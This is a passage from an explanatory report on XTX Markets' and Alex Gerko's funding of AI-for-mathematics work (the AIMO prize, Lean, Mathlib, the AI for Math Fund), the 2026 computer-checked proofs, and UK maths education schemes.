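Users of an online forum about Lean raised most of the objections to the prize within days of its launch. Renshaw (2023), in *AI Math Olympiad Prize*, thought the best route to gold was for models to work with formal proofs, which a computer can check. Buzzard, who had not yet joined the committee, preferred ordinary language because many Olympiad problems require an answer as well as a proof. In the first problem of 2023, for example, contestants had to find all composite numbers with a certain property, and the expected answer was the powers of primes. A program could reply "the numbers with that property", which is true and provable but does not solve the problem, and it is hard to write a formal rule that excludes every such reply. Another user, Miroslav Olšák, suggested that a person could check the answer while a computer checked the proof.

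Buzzard's point is a good one, but informal proofs are harder to check. Nemotron's automated judges put its IMO total at about 32 points, two more than the human graders gave it, because on the two hardest problems the judges credited work that the graders did not accept. A separate panel of AI models made the same mistake. Joseph Myers, another forum user, had raised the more practical concerns that a program could produce a 1,000-page proof, so the rules would need a length limit, and that XTX might have to pay the graders.

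The progress prizes avoided this difficulty by not asking for proofs, so a lucky guess scored the same as sound reasoning. The June 2026 contest removes that weakness. The Fields Model Initiative also runs a research competition on entries from the third contest, in which participants must determine whether a model solved a problem robustly or relied on a superficial pattern.

Buzzard also reported, after talking to XTX, that the firm would decide what counted as partial progress. Jason Rute, a researcher in AI for mathematics, complained that the launch announcement left out the entry criteria, the sharing protocol and the limits on computing. The advisory committee only partly addresses these concerns, since its role is advisory and XTX funds the prize. XTX has little room to change the main target, because the IMO sets the standard for gold. Its power over the approved competitions matters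 more, because no open model, however good, can win until the organizers hold a contest with suitable problems, graders and computing limits.

Rute predicted that a company might reach gold with a closed system that was ineligible for the prize, and that other teams would then rush to reproduce the result in public. Renshaw replied that this "sounds like a good outcome to me". This is roughly what happened between July 2025 and July 2026, though Nvidia and Moonshot had commercial reasons to build strong open models anyway. Rute also worried that so much money would make teams stop sharing partial results. Buzzard had heard from current and former Google DeepMind staff that this was already common. The prize does at least require its winners to publish.

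The contests' own effect on the field is harder to judge. Numina's problem collection is a lasting contribution. Nvidia used data and techniques from the NemoSkills entry to train its Llama Nemotron Ultra model, and Ivan Moshkov, who was first author on the NemoSkills paper, also led the report on Nemotron's IMO gold. But Nitarach's program used an OpenAI model that needed no further training, and it scored 42 in its best run, on harder problems than NemoSkills had faced. Nemotron's reinforcement learning alone used more than 1,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips at a time, which no progress prize would have paid for. The contests probably helped spread data and skills, but most of the improvement in scores came from models that large companies built for their own reasons.

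### Gerko's stated reasons

Gerko has said little publicly about why he backs AI in mathematics. When the prize launched, it was Simon Coyle, the firm's head of philanthropy, who explained its purpose in Finance Magnates' *XTX Markets Launches $10M AI-MO Prize to Elevate AI in Math Olympiad*. The second and third contests list Gerko, Coyle and the committee among their authors. In December 2024, when XTX helped launch the AI for Math Fund, Gerko said AI was transforming other sciences and he expected mathematics to be next. He wanted to give mathematicians the tools to advance their field. He does not appear to have spoken publicly about AI risk, safety or regulation.

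## Grants for proof-checking software and for mathematics education

### How Lean checks a proof

No program can yet mark proofs written in ordinary language with full reliability. Nvidia's automated judges, for example, gave Nemotron's Olympiad proofs higher marks than human graders did. Lean, a programming language that dates from 2013, avoids this problem by requiring every step to be written in a form that a computer can check. Much of the money Gerko and XTX have given for mathematical software has gone to Lean or to projects that use it.

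This is a complete Lean theorem, with its proof, showing that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```
theorem sum_of_evens (a b m n : Nat)
    (ha : a = 2 * m) (hb : b = 2 * n) :
    a + b = 2 * (m + n) := by
  rw [ha, hb, Nat.mul_add]
```

The first line names the theorem and introduces four natural numbers. The second states two assumptions, labelled ha and hb, that a is twice m and b is twice n. The third states the conclusion, that a + b is twice the sum m + n and therefore even. The last line is the proof. With the command rw, short for "rewrite", Lean replaces a with 2 * m and b with 2 * n, which turns the conclusion into 2 * m + 2 * n = 2 * (m + n). It then applies Nat.mul_add, the rule for multiplying out brackets, to the right-hand side. Both sides are now identical, so Lean accepts the proof. If the conclusion had contained m * n instead of m + n, Lean would have found no sum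 to multiply out and reported an error.

Nat.mul_add is an already proved theorem that comes with Lean. Mathlib is a much larger library of such theorems, which anyone can use and add to. In late 2025 it had over 1.9 million lines by more than 500 contributors, according to the Mathlib Initiative's *Roadmap*. It includes the result above as Even.add, so nobody needs to prove that again, but an author who needs a theorem that Mathlib lacks has to prove it first, along with any missing results it depends on.

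In autoformalization, an AI model translates a sentence such as "the sum of two even numbers is even" into Lean. The model writes both the formal statement and its proof, but Lean can only check that the proof establishes the statement, so someone still has to check that the statement means the same as the original sentence. Suppose the model correctly assumed that a is even but also assumed, by mistake, that a = 2 * m + 1, which would make a odd. No number can satisfy both assumptions, so the theorem would apply to nothing, and Lean would accept a proof of any conclusion, even that a + b = 7.

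### Who gave what

| Announced | Donor | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | XTX | AI for Math Fund | $9.2 million, later raised to $18 million |
| Winter 2024–25 | XTX | Numina | €3 million |
| July 2025 | Gerko | Lean FRO | $5 million |
| July 2025 | Gerko | Mathlib | $5 million |
| March 2026 | XTX and Renaissance Philanthropy | AI for Math Fund | $13.5 million |

Gerko made the two gifts of July 2025 in his own name. Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, planned to use its half to let mathematicians work partly in natural language and to connect formal proofs with ordinary ones, according to Renaissance Philanthropy's *Lean FRO and Mathlib receive $10M from XTX Markets Founder Alex Gerko*. Lean FRO's other donors include the Sloan and Simons foundations, and its *About* page records that in July 2026 Amazon announced the largest single donation in the organization's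 history.

The other half paid for a new Mathlib Initiative within Renaissance Philanthropy, a non-profit that runs funds for science. Experienced volunteers review each proposed addition to Mathlib, and the Initiative considers this review the main limit on the library's growth. When the Initiative began, about 300 proposed additions were waiting, with a median wait of around two weeks. It planned to hire research mathematicians as reviewers, so that by September 2026 authors would get a response within a week in 90% of review rounds.

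XTX's own money has gone mainly through the AI for Math Fund, which it set up with Renaissance Philanthropy. The fund would pay for software, datasets, teaching materials and other support for the field, and high-risk research ideas, according to Markets Media's *XTX Markets is Founding Donor of AI for Math Fund* (2024). Tom Kalil, the head of Renaissance Philanthropy, told Bloomberg Law's *Billionaire Gerko’s XTX Markets Pours Millions Into AI for Math* (2024) that the ultimate goal was a digital assistant for mathematicians like the ones programmers already had.

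The fund received 280 applications, and according to UCLA, XTX doubled its contribution because so many were good. In September 2025 the fund awarded the $18 million to 29 projects, an average of about $620,000 each. Of the $13.5 million that followed, $10.5 million was for a second round of grants and $3 million for micro-grants and other support. Renaissance Philanthropy (2026), which announced this funding, did not specify how much of it came from XTX. Recipients in the second round must make all their code, data and results public.

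### Three funded projects, and Numina

One of the 29 grants went to David Roe and Andrew Sutherland of MIT and Chris Birkbeck of the University of East Anglia, who are connecting Mathlib to the LMFDB, an online database of number theory. Mathlib has around 100,000 results and the LMFDB over a billion, according to MIT News' *MIT affiliates win AI for Math grants to accelerate mathematical discovery*. The team wants to make the database's entries available in Mathlib as assertions that have not yet been formally proved. Roe argues that a person or an AI model looking for a proof may consider a huge number of facts, but only the few that end up in the proof need to be formally proved.

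Sutherland's example was a step in Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that depends on a fact about a particular curve. Software can verify the fact easily, but a person could not realistically prove it by hand, and Sutherland thought it might be hard to formalize. Less than a year later, AI agents at Anthropic formalized that step by the second day of their work on the theorem. The LMFDB project still makes sense, because those agents would need about a thousand years to prove a billion statements at the same rate, though most entries in the database are simpler.

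Another project, whose team includes Antoine Bosselut of EPFL in Switzerland, is building open-source tools to formalize whole mathematical documents instead of single statements (Renaissance Philanthropy's *Document-Level Autoformalization* describes the plan). A much smaller grant of £114,000 pays for work at the University of York on proving the conjectures that arise when checking that software behaves as intended (*Researchers receive £114k For new AI project*, University of York, 2025).

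XTX had also given €3 million to Numina, the winner of the first AIMO progress prize. Numina was aiming for a public collection of up to a million formal problems and proofs that AI models could learn from, and the grant was to help it formalize up to 100,000 of them. In Silicon Canals' *Project Numina Receives €3m Research Grant From XTX Markets*, Timothy Gowers, one of the AIMO Prize's advisers, said that few mathematicians use Lean because it takes so long to learn, and that good automatic formalization would remove most of that barrier. Numina has since produced LiveLeanTriathlon, a test for AI systems that prove theorems or translate them into Lean. It draws on many fields of mathematics and is meant to be closer to research than earlier tests, which relied largely on competition problems.

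The most recent project in this area on XTX Markets' *News* page is Formal Frontier, which the Mathlib Initiative announced in 2026. XTX does not list a funding amount for it there.

### The computer-checked proofs of 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic, in which XTX has invested, published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of its Claude agents wrote it in 11 days, with only occasional guidance from people on what to do next. The proof is in Lean and uses Mathlib throughout. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* credits two earlier projects, one of them led by Kevin Buzzard at Imperial College London, from which the agents adapted 106 files. The result has 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines, more than five times the length of Mathlib.

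Mathlib also helped guard against proving the wrong statement. It already contained a formal statement of Fermat's Last Theorem, and a separate program confirmed that the agents had proved exactly that statement, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*.

A month later the AI company Axiom Math published an even longer formalization, of the classification of finite simple groups. These groups are the building blocks of all finite systems of symmetry, and the original proof takes up about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), AI agents directed by the company's staff wrote the 43.1 million lines of the Lean version in 24 days. It almost certainly uses Mathlib too, since Mathlib contains Lean's standard definition of a group. The work turned up 34 significant problems in the published argument and many small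 errors, including mistakes that decades of reading had missed.

Gerko's gift contributed only a little to these results. Mathlib dates from 2017 and was already close to its present size when the Mathlib Initiative began, and neither company needed a funder like XTX to pay for its agents.

The new proofs have also changed what Lean's developers need money for. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, observed in September that people no longer have to write Lean themselves because AI can do it. There is therefore less reason to make Lean easier to write, which was one purpose of Gerko's $5 million for Lean FRO. Making it easier to read is still useful because people have to check the statements.

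The review queue has become a bigger problem. Anthropic's proof is not yet in a form that Mathlib would accept, and even without the automatically generated filler it has about 10.5 million lines. At Mathlib's average rate of growth since 2017, adding that much would take more than forty years. An alternative called Tau Ceti, a second library that builds on Mathlib, already existed when Anthropic's agents began their work. The Mathlib Initiative and Lean FRO had helped to start it in July 2026. People decide what Tau Ceti should cover, AI models write all the code, and other models review it against published criteria. Among other things, the reviewers look for theorems that are true only because their assumptions can never hold, like the faulty version of the even-number theorem above. Mathlib's contributors may adapt what they like from Tau Ceti, but nothing passes into Mathlib automatically.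 Contributors to Tau Ceti pay for their own AI use, and the project says it barely has a budget even for reviews. A donor could now probably do more good by paying for those reviews than for more formal proofs.

### Maths circles

Gerko's main project in schools is Axiom Maths, a British education charity he set up (not the AI company Axiom Math). It pays for maths circles in schools across England and Wales, in which small groups of pupils meet every week with a mentor, usually a member of the school's staff. The pupils work on hard problems, many on topics outside the National Curriculum, and get used to being stuck for a while before they solve them. The circles' curriculum runs for five years, from age 11 to 16. Axiom Maths' *Frequently Asked Questions* compares the circles to band practice, which adds to music lessons without replacing them.

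Schools choose the pupils, following Axiom Maths' guidance, *Who to recruit*. The charity asks them to invite every pupil who did well in maths at primary school and is eligible for the pupil premium, extra government funding for disadvantaged children. These pupils should make up at least 30% of each circle. The charity also asks schools to consider other kinds of disadvantage and look for children who are enthusiastic about maths.

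Gerko has reportedly given £25 million to this work since 2020. The charity received £3.39 million and spent £3.67 million in the year to August 2024, according to the charity directory Charici, so some of the £25 million may be a pledge for later years.

### Scholarships and universities

XTX's largest single grant is the $40 million it committed in April 2026 to the Global Talent Fund, which helps medal winners at the international science Olympiads study at leading universities. The fund took on 30 scholars in 2024 and 47 in 2025, and the grant will pay for 50 new scholars a year for three years, starting in 2026. According to XTX Markets (2026), over 80% of the current scholars are at Oxford or Cambridge, and the fund's scholars make up a third of the mathematics students who started at Trinity College, Cambridge, in 2025. The grant will also fund Olympiad training in countries where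 a few volunteers now run it, and research on how talented people contribute to science.

In Britain, XTX has committed £26 million to pure mathematics research at universities. It also supports the Martingale Foundation, which gives scholarships to postgraduates from low-income backgrounds and has pledged to support 800 of them by 2030. Gerko is also behind the 1729 school for mathematically gifted children, which was due to open in London in September 2026. The school is named after the smallest number that is the sum of two positive cubes in two different ways (1³ + 12³ and 9³ + 10³).

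### Totals and reasons

XTX says it has committed over £350 million to charities since 2020, which is about a fifth of what its British companies earned after tax in 2025. More than £90 million of it was for British charities and educational institutions, mainly to help students go further in mathematics. The AIMO Prize, the AI for Math Fund, the Numina grant and Gerko's own gift to Lean and Mathlib add up to roughly $55 million, or a little over £40 million, including the $5 million grand prize, which nobody has won. Mathematics education in Britain has therefore received about twice as much as AI for mathematics.

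Gerko has given a more personal reason for the education grants than for the AI ones. According to Kotova, he said in 2023 that he had stayed interested in maths education because it had taken him from a troubled past to a very successful career. When XTX announced the $40 million, he said that Olympiad medallists have extraordinary potential but often lack the opportunity to study at elite universities. Recruitment can hardly be the main purpose of the grants because XTX's research team is so small, although the firm does employ mathematicians and could benefit from a larger supply of them.

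### Do the schemes favour pupils who are already ahead?

All these schemes select people who are good at mathematics, though children who struggle with it arguably need the money more. Axiom Maths argues that many able children from poor families do not stay ahead. By the charity's figures, 11,260 children in the poorest fifth of postcodes were top performers in maths at age 11, but only 5,866 were at 16. It also surveyed 2,000 pupils aged roughly 10 to 14. High attainers at secondary school were 25% less likely than those still at primary school to call maths fun, 40% more likely to say it was not challenging enough, and twice as likely to call it boring. The change was largest among disadvantaged pupils, while lower attainers' attitudes moved in the opposite direction.

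These figures are a good reason to think that something goes wrong, but they exaggerate how much a maths circle could fix. Some children score highly at 11 partly by luck, and they would tend to slip back by 16 however well they were taught. The two exams also set different standards for a top performer. A fairer measure of the disadvantage would be how many more poor children drop out of the top group than better-off children with the same scores at 11. The 30% minimum is also fairly modest, because it lets a school give up to 70% of the places to pupils not eligible for the pupil premium.

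The objection applies more strongly to the Global Talent Fund, whose scholars have already won medals. XTX points out that success at the Mathematical Olympiad is one of the strongest predictors of later scientific achievement, but medallists might do equally well without a scholarship. A scholarship probably helps a student from a rich family very little and a student from a poor country a great deal, because Oxford and Cambridge charge overseas students high fees. XTX's announcement does not mention a limit on family income. The money for Olympiad training in poorer countries is easier to defend, because it reaches children whom nobody has noticed yet.

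There is little evidence so far on whether maths circles work. Axiom Maths says two interns helped evaluate two years of data in the summer of 2025, but the charity does not appear to have published the results or the number of pupils it reaches. Comparing members with other pupils would be misleading because schools choose children who are already keen on maths. The charity could get a much better answer by allocating some places by lottery among equally suitable pupils, then comparing the results at 16 of those who got a place and those who didn't.
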